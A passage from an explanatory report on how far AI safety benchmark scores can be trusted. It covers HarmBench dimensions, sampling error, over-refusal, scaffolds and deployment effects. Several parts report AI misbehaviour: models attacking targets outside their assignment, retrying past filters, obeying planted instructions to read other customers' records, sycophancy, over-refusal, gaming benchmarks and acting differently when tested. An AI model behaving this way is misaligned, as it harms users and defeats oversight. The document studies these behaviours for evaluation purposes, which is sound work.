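To test for this, Stewart and colleagues used the results that HELM Safety publishes for each item. Two language models had marked every response on a five-point scale, and the auditors counted a pass only when both gave full marks. They then hid a fifth of the results, fitted several statistical models to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden fifth. They did this for five random splits. If a single tendency to refuse produces the results, one ability for each AI model should predict about as well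 as several. With $d$ abilities, the formula becomes:

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik} - b_{jk})\right)$$

The auditors' preferred version has three abilities, one each for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and copyright, and each item depends on only one of them. Another version has an ability for each of HarmBench's seven subject areas. The auditors also fitted versions with two to ten abilities in which any item could depend on any ability.

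They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual result. Lower is better, and giving every result a probability of 0.5 would score 0.693.

| Statistical model | Abilities | Log-loss on hidden results |
|---|---|---|
| One ability, discrimination varies by item | 1 | 0.470 |
| One ability, same discrimination for all items | 1 | 0.330 |
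| One ability, discrimination varies, each item has a minimum chance of a pass | 1 | 0.322 |
| Any item can depend on any ability | 2 to 10 | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Direct, scenario and copyright | 3 | 0.258 |
| Seven subject areas | 7 | 0.255 |

The result for three abilities, 0.258, should be compared with 0.322, the best result for a single ability. Comparing it with 0.470 would exaggerate the advantage of three. The typical chance given to the actual result rose from about 72% with one ability to about 77% with three. The gain was modest but almost the same size in all five splits. A version with seven abilities predicts slightly better than one with three but has about 30% more quantities to fit. The auditors therefore prefer three, though they claim only that one is too few.

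The three abilities are related but distinct. Direct and scenario requests correlate at 0.785, while copyright correlates with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that the copyright correlations are lower because reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training. A model that never learned a song's lyrics may pass the item without identifying the request as harmful.

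Copyright might then account for the whole result, so the auditors removed the copyright items and repeated the test. The two-ability model still predicted better than the single-ability model in every split, but the gap was much smaller, with an average log-loss of 0.278 against 0.293. The single-ability model in this test also lacked the minimum chance of a pass, which had helped greatly on the full set, so adding it might narrow the gap further. The case for scoring copyright separately is strong, but there is less support for separating direct requests from scenarios, and Stewart and colleagues do not go as far as calling them two distinct attributes.

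A total may not have to measure a single attribute. The auditors, not HELM Safety's makers, proposed harmful refusal as a construct. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's health that need not rise and fall together. But anyone who adds up different things has to justify the weights. The weights in HarmBench's total depend only on how many items of each type the benchmark contains, and it is hard to see why copyright should count for a quarter of a model's safety.

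The newest models in the audit date from late 2025, and the pool is a convenience sample in which many models come from the same few developers. The results also depend on HELM's two judges, and HarmBench's own scoring method might produce a different pattern.

### Items on which developers differ

If a single tendency to refuse explains the results, two models with equally strong tendencies should have the same chance of passing a given item, whether they come from OpenAI or Anthropic. When models from different groups have equally strong tendencies but pass an item at different rates, psychologists call this differential item functioning.

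One group of models can be safer on average without any item being flagged. In the audit, closed models passed 78% of HarmBench items and open models passed 51%, but Stewart and colleagues flagged no items in that comparison because the open models did worse in roughly the way their lower overall ability would predict.

For developers, they compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic, the only two companies with at least eight models in the pool. They sorted the models into three bands of ability and compared the odds of passing each item within each band, using the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio:

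$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{\sum_{s} p_s\, f'_s / n_s}{\sum_{s} f_s\, p'_s / n_s}$$

In band $s$, $p_s$ and $f_s$ are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail the item, $p'_s$ and $f'_s$ are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic models, and $n_s$ is the total. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If eight OpenAI models pass and two fail, while two Anthropic models pass and three fail, the ratio for that band alone is 6.

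With 398 items, some ratios will be extreme by chance. So the auditors simulated 5,000 sets of results in which developers made no difference and noted the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its actual ratio was more extreme than the most extreme ratio in 95% of the simulations.

Matching models on the single score flagged 13 items, but matching them separately on the direct, scenario and copyright abilities left only 1 flagged. With a second method, the number fell from 17 to 2.

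Most of the 13 flags probably appeared because the single score combines different abilities. Suppose one developer's models were better on copyright and the other's were better on direct requests. Two models with the same total would then differ on many individual items, and matching them on each ability separately would remove most of the flags. The developers would still differ, but the difference would appear in their models' ability scores instead of in the items. Stewart and colleagues also note that, because they estimated each ability from the same items they were testing, the estimate can absorb a developer's influence on those items.

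At a looser cutoff, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm on each item, the auditors flagged 94 items on the single score and 50 after separate matching, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Two cybercrime items also stood out when they matched models within HarmBench's seven subject areas. However, models from one developer share training methods, so treating them as independent may produce too many flags. The groups are too small for the audit to settle whether the two companies' models differ in particular areas, but it does show that equal HarmBench totals would be poor evidence that they don't differ.

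### Agreement with similar measures

Models that rank high on one refusal benchmark should rank high on others. If benchmarks with the same label rank models differently, either some of them don't measure the attribute they're labeled with, or the label covers several attributes.

In September 2026, Desai and colleagues compared how 56 benchmarks, 39 for safety and 17 for capability, ranked 53 models. They labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as refusal, bias or reasoning, and dropped eight whose rankings were saturated or unreliable. Capability benchmarks with the same label consistently ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and safety detection, the correlations between rankings varied widely and were frequently near or below zero. The researchers don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since a concept like bias may have many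 parts that vary separately. But readers can't assume that a model would rank similarly on two refusal benchmarks.

Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. Two refusal tests with the same type of judge could therefore agree partly because the judges make the same mistakes.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead used models' results to group eight safety benchmarks. They ran the benchmarks on up to 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations between benchmarks, to the 134 models with complete results. One dimension explained 47% of the variation in ability, two explained 69% and three explained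 77%.

| Dimension | Benchmarks | How they are marked |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

The dimension names are the researchers' own summaries. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities correlate strongly, at 0.89. But Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench also test whether models refuse harmful requests, and neither belongs to the refusal dimension. This fits the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found.

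The three dimensions may partly reflect how researchers marked the answers (see the right-hand column). A language model judges every benchmark in the first group, and the only two benchmarks that rely on matching phrases form the third group. Researchers could test this explanation by marking all eight benchmarks with the same judge and repeating the analysis.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only "at least two" dimensions as robust, and one of their criteria favoured two rather than three. Their main analysis also assigned each benchmark a single ability, so it could not have revealed a split inside HarmBench like the one in the audit. Still, the two studies used different models and methods, and both found that more than one number is needed.

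### Separation from different measures

A refusal score should be distinguishable from measures of other traits, most obviously over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that look harmful. OR-Bench-Hard tests for over-refusal by giving models credit for answering such requests. In data from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, models' abilities on OR-Bench-Hard correlate at between −0.67 and −0.77 with their abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often.

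Averaging refusal and over-refusal scores hides how strict a model is. A model that refused everything would get 100% on a refusal test and 0% on an over-refusal test, and a model that refused nothing would get the reverse, so both would average 50%. Reversing the over-refusal score before averaging gives a coherent measure of strictness, but it ranks the model that refuses everything first. It is better to report the two scores side by side.

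The other main rival explanation for a score is general capability. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score, as Desai and colleagues recount. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, its scores will rise with each new generation of models even if nobody has worked on safety.

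The newer data support this for some kinds of benchmark but not others. Desai and colleagues found that rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. A single shared ability predicted results on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it predicted results on two capability benchmarks. Privacy and unsafe behaviour had a strong but negative relationship with capability, so a general capability score would still predict much of the result. For refusal and over-refusal, the strongest relationship was instead the trade-off between them, and OR-Bench was much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The 2024 worry therefore applies less to refusal scores than to ethics scores.

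BBQ, a test of social bias, is an example of a safety benchmark whose scores can also reflect capability. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. They add that BBQ is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

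A safety score that correlates with capability may still be valid, since a more capable model might really be better at recognising harm. The analysis also did not account for a general ability that could raise scores on every kind of test. But when a developer claims that a new model is safer, the safety benchmark adds little evidence if a capability score would have predicted the same improvement.

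### Sampling error

The 94% score has a margin of about 1.5 points either way, and a rival's 92% on the same 1,000 items has a slightly larger one. If the two models had answered separate sets of items, the margin on the difference would be about 2.2 points, and the 2-point lead could be chance. Because they answered the same items, a paired comparison can often do better. Let $b$ be the number of items that only the first model passes and $c$ the number that only the second passes. The standard error of the difference in scores is:

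$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

If $b$ is 30 and $c$ is 10, the 95% margin is about 1.2 points and the lead is probably real. If $b$ is 70 and $c$ is 50, the lead is still 2 points, but the margin is 2.1 and the comparison is inconclusive. A reader who sees only the two scores can't tell which case applies.

Few benchmark papers include even the simpler calculation. Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Yu and colleagues found acknowledgements of uncertainty in 94% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed, but these were typically disclaimers.

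These formulas assume independent items. If a benchmark contains ten rewordings of each of 100 requests, and a model nearly always treats the rewordings alike, the 1,000 items provide little more information than 100 would, and the margin is close to 5 points.

Results also vary when the test is repeated. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues sent the same items to the same models again and compared the marks. The marks changed on a median of 2.8% of items with a stable classifier as judge, and 25% with a text-similarity judge. Many of these changes may cancel out in the average, but they make it hard to draw conclusions about individual items.

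Errors by the judge can also consistently bias the score in one direction. If the judge for the invented model overlooks half of the unsafe responses, the model's true failure rate is 12%, rather than the measured 6%. This 6-point error is four times the margin of 1.5 points, and adding items would not reduce it. The only remedy is to have people mark a sample of the responses and compare their marks with the judge's.

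Choosing items well can at least make testing cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten items were enough to estimate scores on several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A program picks each item based on the model's earlier answers. Retesting after every update then becomes practical. But the short test only estimates the full benchmark's score, and it has the same faults in coverage and marking.

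### Training towards the benchmark

A developer can pass all these checks and then make the score meaningless by training on the items. Before the training, passing an item was a sign of a general tendency to refuse. Afterwards, the model may pass because it has learned that particular item. If the developer trained on a share $m$ of the items and the model now passes all of them, while it would refuse a share $p$ of new requests, the expected score is:

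$$S = m + (1 - m)\,p$$

A model that refuses only 80% of new requests would score 94% if its developer had trained it on 70% of the items.

Training can raise a score for the right reason, as when a developer trains a model to refuse many kinds of harmful requests and it then refuses more of them everywhere, not just on the benchmark. Intermediate cases include training on requests that imitate the benchmark's style, and training several versions and releasing the one with the best score. A developer can also raise the score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Yu and colleagues connect the dependence on fixed metrics with Goodhart's law, the observation that when people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

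Outsiders can rarely inspect a developer's training data, and developers may include benchmark items by accident when they collect text from the internet. The best check is to write new items by the same method and compare the results. A model that passes 94% of the published items and 80% of the new ones has probably learned the published ones, provided other models don't also score lower on the new items. An over-refusal test will usually reveal a model that has simply become stricter. Neither check is enough if the model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently.

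### The case for publishing results item by item

Most of these checks need a table of which models passed which items. Stewart and colleagues could audit HELM Safety only because its makers publish one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that every evaluator should publish such a table, and introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

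One of its examples is a test of basic deduction from a collection called bAbI. A typical item states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models passed them, the groups largely matched the animal in the correct answer. Some models apparently did well on certain items because they favoured a particular animal, a bias unrelated to deduction that the average score did not reveal.

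The usual objection to publishing items is that they end up in training data. But according to the paper, openness also helps developers filter the items out and outsiders detect contamination, and evaluators can keep some items back, delay publication or restrict access. Another objection is the extra work, but evaluators already have the responses and mainly need to convert and upload them.

Publishing responses to a safety benchmark is also risky, because a response that fails an item may contain dangerous instructions. An evaluator could instead publish only the marks, with a code and general category for each item. That would be enough to test for dimensions, compare developers and calculate paired margins of error. Checking the judge or the content coverage would still require the text, which the evaluator could perhaps share with approved auditors.

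### What a score supports after passing every check

If the 94% score passes all of these checks, the developer can claim that this version of the model refuses between about 92.5% and 95.5% of requests like those in the benchmark. If the paired comparison is conclusive, the developer can also claim that the model refuses more of these requests than its rival does. It can attribute the difference to a stronger tendency to refuse, because it has shown that greater capability, a lenient judge and indiscriminate refusal are unlikely explanations.

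This is enough to decide which of several models to test further, or to notice that an update has weakened the model's refusals. HarmBench's total score does not currently support a claim this strong, although separate scores for direct requests, scenarios and copyright come closer. Even the strongest version of the claim applies only to the model in the tester's minimal system, with a bare prompt and no scaffold or tools.

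## Checking whether the score holds once the model is built into a system

The hospital's chatbot may differ in eight ways from the bare set-up in which the invented model scored 94%. The firm that builds the chatbot writes a system prompt, and may add a scaffold, tools and filters. The firm may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own examples, or compress the weights so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. It may rent the model from a hosting provider other than the developer, and the provider or the developer may update the model without telling anyone. Any of these changes could affect how often the chatbot refuses.

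*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes a system's behaviour as $B = f(M, S, C)$, where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything the builder puts around them and $C$ is the context of use. A test of $M$ alone can't show, for example, that one clinical tool makes the model ask about allergies before it answers and another doesn't. The argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how big such differences usually are, and a hospital could ignore them if they never exceeded a point on the benchmark.

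### Fine-tuning and compression

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training examples are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which fine-tuning a small Llama 2 chat model on school mathematics problems compromised its safety training. In another experiment, examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats did the most damage. As few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety, according to studies cited in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026). Screening the training data for toxic content would not prevent this, because the examples contain no toxic content.

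A firm that only checks whether fine-tuning improved its product can easily miss damage to the model's safety. *SPQR* (2025) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, output quality and adherence to prompts often stayed level or improved while harmful behaviour returned.

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights. A 4-bit copy allows sixteen values per weight and takes up about a quarter of the space. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals and found shifts in opposite directions in two of them. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens (short pieces of text) of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content on 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts,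 compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, so it had become more cautious in general. The third model showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Random errors as large as the rounding errors had an average effect close to zero, while reversing the actual rounding errors reversed the shifts. The exact 4-bit format also mattered, and one format from the program llama.cpp produced no shift in either model. A firm therefore can't infer much about a copy's refusals from the fact that it is 4-bit, and Kaya concludes that each copy needs to be compared with its original. The models tested were much smaller than those behind most commercial products, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

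Earlier findings on ordinary compression are inconclusive, according to *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), and moderate compression has sometimes improved resistance to jailbreaks. Harsher compression looks worse. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) tested three models on the bias benchmark BBQ and found that 6% to 21% of the items that had shown no bias at full precision showed some stereotyping at 3 bits.

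### Hosts and silent updates

Many companies can host a model whose weights are public. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines a Chinese platform that listed 29 providers in late 2025, 23 of which offered the same DeepSeek models. The hosts differed in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Li and colleagues recommend treating each host's version at each point in time as a separate service. They did not measure safety, and they work for the company whose platform supplied the data.

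*Silent Updates* (2026) documents differences that are more likely to affect safety. Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not have that filter. Two other hosts serve the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, but only one of them discloses the precision of the weights, and no other host in the sample of seven does.

Few researchers have measured how the choice of host affects a safety score. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) provides one partly accidental measurement, because it tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro through three services. The marking program could not read 3.0% of the multiple-choice answers that came through OpenRouter, compared with 0.6% from each of Google's own two services. Unreadable answers counted as unsafe, so the host alone might have lowered the model's score by about two points. However, the services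 may have handled different mixes of questions, so the comparison is imperfect.

Gringras also found that 2,000 answers recorded for Gemini 3 Pro had come from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and discarded them. Without that check, the older model's sycophancy scores would have appeared under the newer model's name.

Even an announced update can make earlier conclusions about a company's models out of date. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) tested whether planted instructions could get AI agents to read another customer's records. Anthropic's models resisted well and the earlier GPT and Gemini models did not, but the newer GPT-5.6 models did about as well as Anthropic's. A firm that had chosen its supplier based on the earlier results would have had to reconsider within one release.

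### Prompts and filters

Gringras tested the effect of wording by putting each question through four calls to a model and changing only the instructions for reviewing the answer. On BBQ, neutral instructions changed accuracy by less than four points. Instructions to look aggressively for bias lowered accuracy for all six models tested, by between 2.3 points (Anthropic's Opus 4.6) and 22.0 points (Mistral Large 2). Most of the losses were on questions where the passage gives the answer. Across the models, the share of "unknown" replies to those questions rose from 9.4% to 31.6%.

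On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite popular misconceptions, aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised accuracy for all six models, by up to 18.7 points. Gringras presents both results as descriptive because the analysis did not include the statistical tests planned for them. Still, a hospital that tells its chatbot to be extra careful should check whether the chatbot has become safer or just less willing to answer.

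When a system has filters, a refusal may come from a filter or from the model. *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle several media, counts an error or an empty response as a refusal by the filter, and a written statement that the model can't help as a refusal by the model. Products from the same developer can have different filters. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that many of the guardrails in apps such as ChatGPT may be missing when another firm uses the model through the API. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tested models on biological research prompts, therefore recommends interpreting differences in refusal between companies as differences between access routes, not between model weights.

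A filter's catch rate in its own test may overstate how much it will improve a system's score. Suppose a filter catches 80% of harmful requests in that test. If it did the same with the 60 requests that the invented model failed to refuse, 12 would get through and the system would score 98.8%. But those 60 are probably the best-disguised requests in the set, and the disguises that worked on the model may also work on the filter. If the filter catches only 30, the other 30 get through and the score is 97%. The firm therefore has to run the complete system on the same items, and also on harmless requests, since the filter will block some of those.

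### Six models in three scaffolds

Gringras's main experiment compared direct use of six models with three scaffolds. The models were the February 2026 versions of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 2. In direct use, the model answers in a single call. The scaffolds work as follows:

- **ReAct:** the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, for up to five rounds. It had a calculator, a notepad and a text search that covered only the prompt.
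- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticises the first answer for safety and accuracy, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the results.

Gringras used four benchmarks. BBQ and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests. The third combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The fourth tests sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In each item the user expresses an opinion, and the model passes if it chooses an answer that resists the pressure to agree. Gringras registered the main hypotheses before collecting data and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

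| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four together | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The figures are changes from direct use in percentage points, averaged over the models. In direct use, the models passed 75.9% of all items.

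Gringras had decided in advance that a difference of less than two points would be too small to affect a deployment decision. By that standard, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were equivalent to direct use overall. On individual benchmarks, though, only four of the twelve combinations in the table met the standard. The multi-agent scaffold's average of −0.8 combines a clear loss on BBQ with a clear gain on TruthfulQA. The loss on BBQ resembles the effect of the aggressive prompts. On questions where the passage gives the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%.

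### Lost answer options and question format

Map-reduce lowered the overall pass rate by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. To find out why, Gringras recorded the text that each call received. Half of the 150 questions in this sample came with answer options, but the options reached only 8 of the 423 worker calls. The model usually left the options out when it split up a question. The workers therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not received.

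Gringras then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 questions on five models. Four models recovered 40% to 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. The new prompt also told the workers to consider the options, so some of the recovery may have come from that instruction rather than from the options themselves.

Patients don't give a chatbot answer options, so this loss would not affect the hospital, but the same scaffold could drop other information. Suppose a patient mentions a penicillin allergy and then asks about a sore throat. If a worker receives only "What is the usual dose of amoxicillin?", nothing in its input shows that the drug is dangerous for this patient. The builder can check for such omissions by reading the input to each call.

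Because of the lost options, Gringras ran a further experiment to test how much question format matters by itself. Five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. Without options, the pass rate rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest with options (57.1%, against 42.1% for Opus 4.6), but Opus 4.6 scored highest without them (75.0%, against 60.0% for GPT-5.2).

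A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open ones, and lenient judging could account for part of these gains of roughly 5 to 20 points. Whatever the cause, a multiple-choice score is weak evidence about a chatbot whose users ask open questions.

Answers from scaffolded models are especially hard to mark because they are often longer. Gringras found that marking refusals by keyword would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a program mistook the pronoun "I" for a choice of option I. This produced a 48-point gap between two frameworks, which shrank to 15 points when Gringras fixed the error. He found the mistake by reading the answers, and no statistical check had revealed it.

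### Scaffolds that help one model and harm another

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by less than half a point, but some models changed much more. Opus 4.6 fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The gap between them shrank from 38 points in direct use to less than three under map-reduce. A buyer who chose Opus 4.6 because it was less sycophantic would have lost nearly all of that advantage by using it in this scaffold.

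One possible explanation is what the models pass on to their workers. When Opus 4.6 split up a question, its sub-questions mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions about half the time, and Llama 4's did about a quarter of the time. For both models, sycophancy was more common when the sub-questions mentioned these things. Gringras looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, and questions that invite such mentions may be harder, so the explanation still needs testing.

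Vishwarupe and colleagues also found that a scaffold's effect depended on the model, in a smaller experiment with three models and four scaffolds. The scaffolds ranged from a plain chatbot to a prompt that explicitly told the model to help users check its answers. Two trained coders, who didn't know which scaffold had produced which transcript, rated how well the answers helped users check them. The explicit prompt raised one model's ratings to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. With only 180 transcripts, an average of 15 for each combination of model and scaffold, the experiment could have missed a small effect on the second model. Even so, a builder can't assume that a safety prompt that works on one model will work on its replacement.

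Gringras describes several limits of his results. The scaffolds were simple, without the web search, memory or outside tools of real products, and his ReAct agent was closer to a model that reasons step by step. Each scaffold also had its own internal prompts, so the prompts, rather than its structure, may explain its effect. An earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions, which could raise or lower Opus 4.6's score. Opus 4.6 also built most of the test software. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the results shrinks the fall under map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6, but the fall remains clear. Bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and over-refusal are stand-ins for more serious dangers, and the study did not test scaffolds on cyberattacks, biological weapons or deliberate deception.

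### Small shares of variance and large shifts

Gringras also calculated that the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds still matter despite this small share, for two reasons.

First, the variation in question is between individual answers, each of which passes or fails. Most of it comes from some questions being harder than others, and even a large change in a pass rate explains little of it. The pass rates were 75.9% for direct use and 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6% for the three scaffolds, so the variance between the four rates is about 0.0009. The variance of single answers with an average pass rate of 73.7% is $0.737 \times 0.263 = 0.194$. The variance between the rates is about 0.4% of this, close to the published 0.5%. Even if a scaffold cut the pass rate from 80% with direct use to 60%, the difference would explain only about 5% of the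 variation between answers in that comparison.

Second, the 0.5% covers only the average effect of each scaffold. Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions, so their changes nearly cancel in that average. The map-reduce losses on TruthfulQA and the gains on XSTest and OR-Bench also partly cancel. Scaffold effects that vary by benchmark explained another 1.5%, and those that vary by model another 0.5%. DeepSeek V3.2's scores on TruthfulQA differed by 47.5 points between the best and worst of the four configurations.

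The 15.1% for benchmarks doesn't mean much either. It mostly reflects that the sycophancy test is harder than BBQ. In direct use, models pass about 34% of sycophancy items and 91% of BBQ items, but this gap doesn't show which model is safer.

### Generalizability theory

Suppose the hospital wants to rank several models by their average score over a few benchmarks and scaffolds. The ranking is useful only if it would stay much the same with other benchmarks and scaffolds of the same general kind. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests, estimates how far it would. It splits the variance in scores into four parts:

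- $V_m$ is the variance between models that persists whatever the benchmark and scaffold.
- $V_{ms}$ is variance because some models suit some scaffolds better than others do.
- $V_{mb}$ is the same for benchmarks.
- $V_r$ is the residual, which includes chance and effects specific to one model in one scaffold on one benchmark.

With $n_s$ scaffolds and $n_b$ benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is:

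$$G = \frac{V_m}{V_m + \dfrac{V_{ms}}{n_s} + \dfrac{V_{mb}}{n_b} + \dfrac{V_r}{n_s n_b}}$$

The denominator is the variance a tester would expect to see between the models' averages, and $G$ is the share of it that reflects lasting differences between models. If $G$ is 1, the ranking would be the same with any benchmarks and scaffolds of this kind, and if it is 0, the ranking depends entirely on which ones the tester picked. Adding scaffolds shrinks the second term of the denominator, adding benchmarks shrinks the third, and adding either shrinks the last.

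The formula omits benchmark difficulty because every model is tested on the same benchmarks, so a hard one lowers all their averages equally. If the hospital instead wanted to know whether a model exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 90%, difficulty would matter and the reliability would be lower.

In a hypothetical example, the variances are $V_m = 4$, $V_{ms} = 2$, $V_{mb} = 24$ and $V_r = 16$, in squared percentage points. The standard deviation is then 2 points for lasting differences between models and nearly 5 points for differences that depend on the benchmark.

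| Scaffolds | Benchmarks | Denominator | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 + 0.5 + 6 + 1 = 11.5 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 + 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 6.25 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 4 | 4 + 0.125 + 6 + 0.25 = 10.375 | 0.39 |

Both larger designs need 64 tests per model, but adding benchmarks helps far more than adding scaffolds. Adding scaffolds to a design with four benchmarks could never raise $G$ above 0.40, while a design with four scaffolds would need 56 benchmarks to reach 0.8. Truong and Koyejo's *AI Measurement Science* recommends using the coefficient this way to plan a test before running it.

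They also warn that this kind of analysis can miss a consistent bias. If a single judge marks every answer and is always lenient towards one developer's style, the analysis counts this leniency as a lasting difference between models, which makes $G$ larger.

### The coefficient in the scaffold study

Gringras estimated a $G$ of 0.251 for his own four benchmarks and four configurations. This would mean that about three-quarters of the variance between the models' averages came from the choice of benchmarks and scaffolds and from chance. The largest component of the variance came from differences between models that varied with the benchmark, as in the invented case. He calculated that $G$ would rise to about 0.51 with 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds.

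However, the 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.879, so the true value could be anywhere from useless to very good. The interval is this wide mainly because the calculation included only five models, too few to estimate how much models differ in general. Gemini 3 Pro was left out because it had no valid sycophancy results. The estimate also depends heavily on which data are included. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark and 0.00 with the faulty records left in.

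The study therefore leaves open whether its average safety score is reliable. As Gringras argues, that uncertainty is reason enough not to approve a product based on the score. Low reliability would not be surprising, given the evidence that safety benchmarks measure several distinct attributes. Until someone repeats the analysis with dozens of models, buyers should look at each benchmark's score separately, measured in the configuration they plan to use.

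### Tests with safeguards switched off

Testers sometimes remove a system's filters because filters can hide what the model would do. In September 2026, *The Next Web* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In a fully simulated environment, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in a substantial minority of runs, several times as often as an earlier OpenAI model did.

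A result like this is good evidence that the model, with those tools and that scaffold, can carry out such an attack and sometimes will. It also supports a comparison of the two models under the same conditions, and it describes any system that runs without the filters, such as a developer's internal research tool or a stolen copy of the model.

A customer can't tell from the model's score alone how often the released product will carry out an attack, because that also depends on how many attempts the safeguards stop. If the model makes one attempt in 30% of runs and the safeguards stop 95% of attempts, an attack gets through in 1.5% of runs. If they stop half, the figure is 15%. A tester can't assume that safeguards that stop 95% of malicious requests will also stop 95% of these attempts, because no user requested them. A filter that reads only the user's messages would have nothing to catch,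 so it would have to examine the model's actions.

An agent may also try again after a filter blocks it. If the filter stops each attempt with probability $c$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1 - c^k$. With $c = 0.95$ and ten attempts, that is about 40%. A safeguard that ends the session after the first blocked attempt would be much more effective than one that only blocks the action.

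The opposite mistake is to credit the model with what the safeguards achieved. In two of the set-ups in *The Stochastic Deputy*, the interface refused every request for another customer's records, whatever the model decided. A result of zero in those set-ups reflects the interface and can't show how the model would behave without it. A developer needs results from tests with the safeguards on and with them off.

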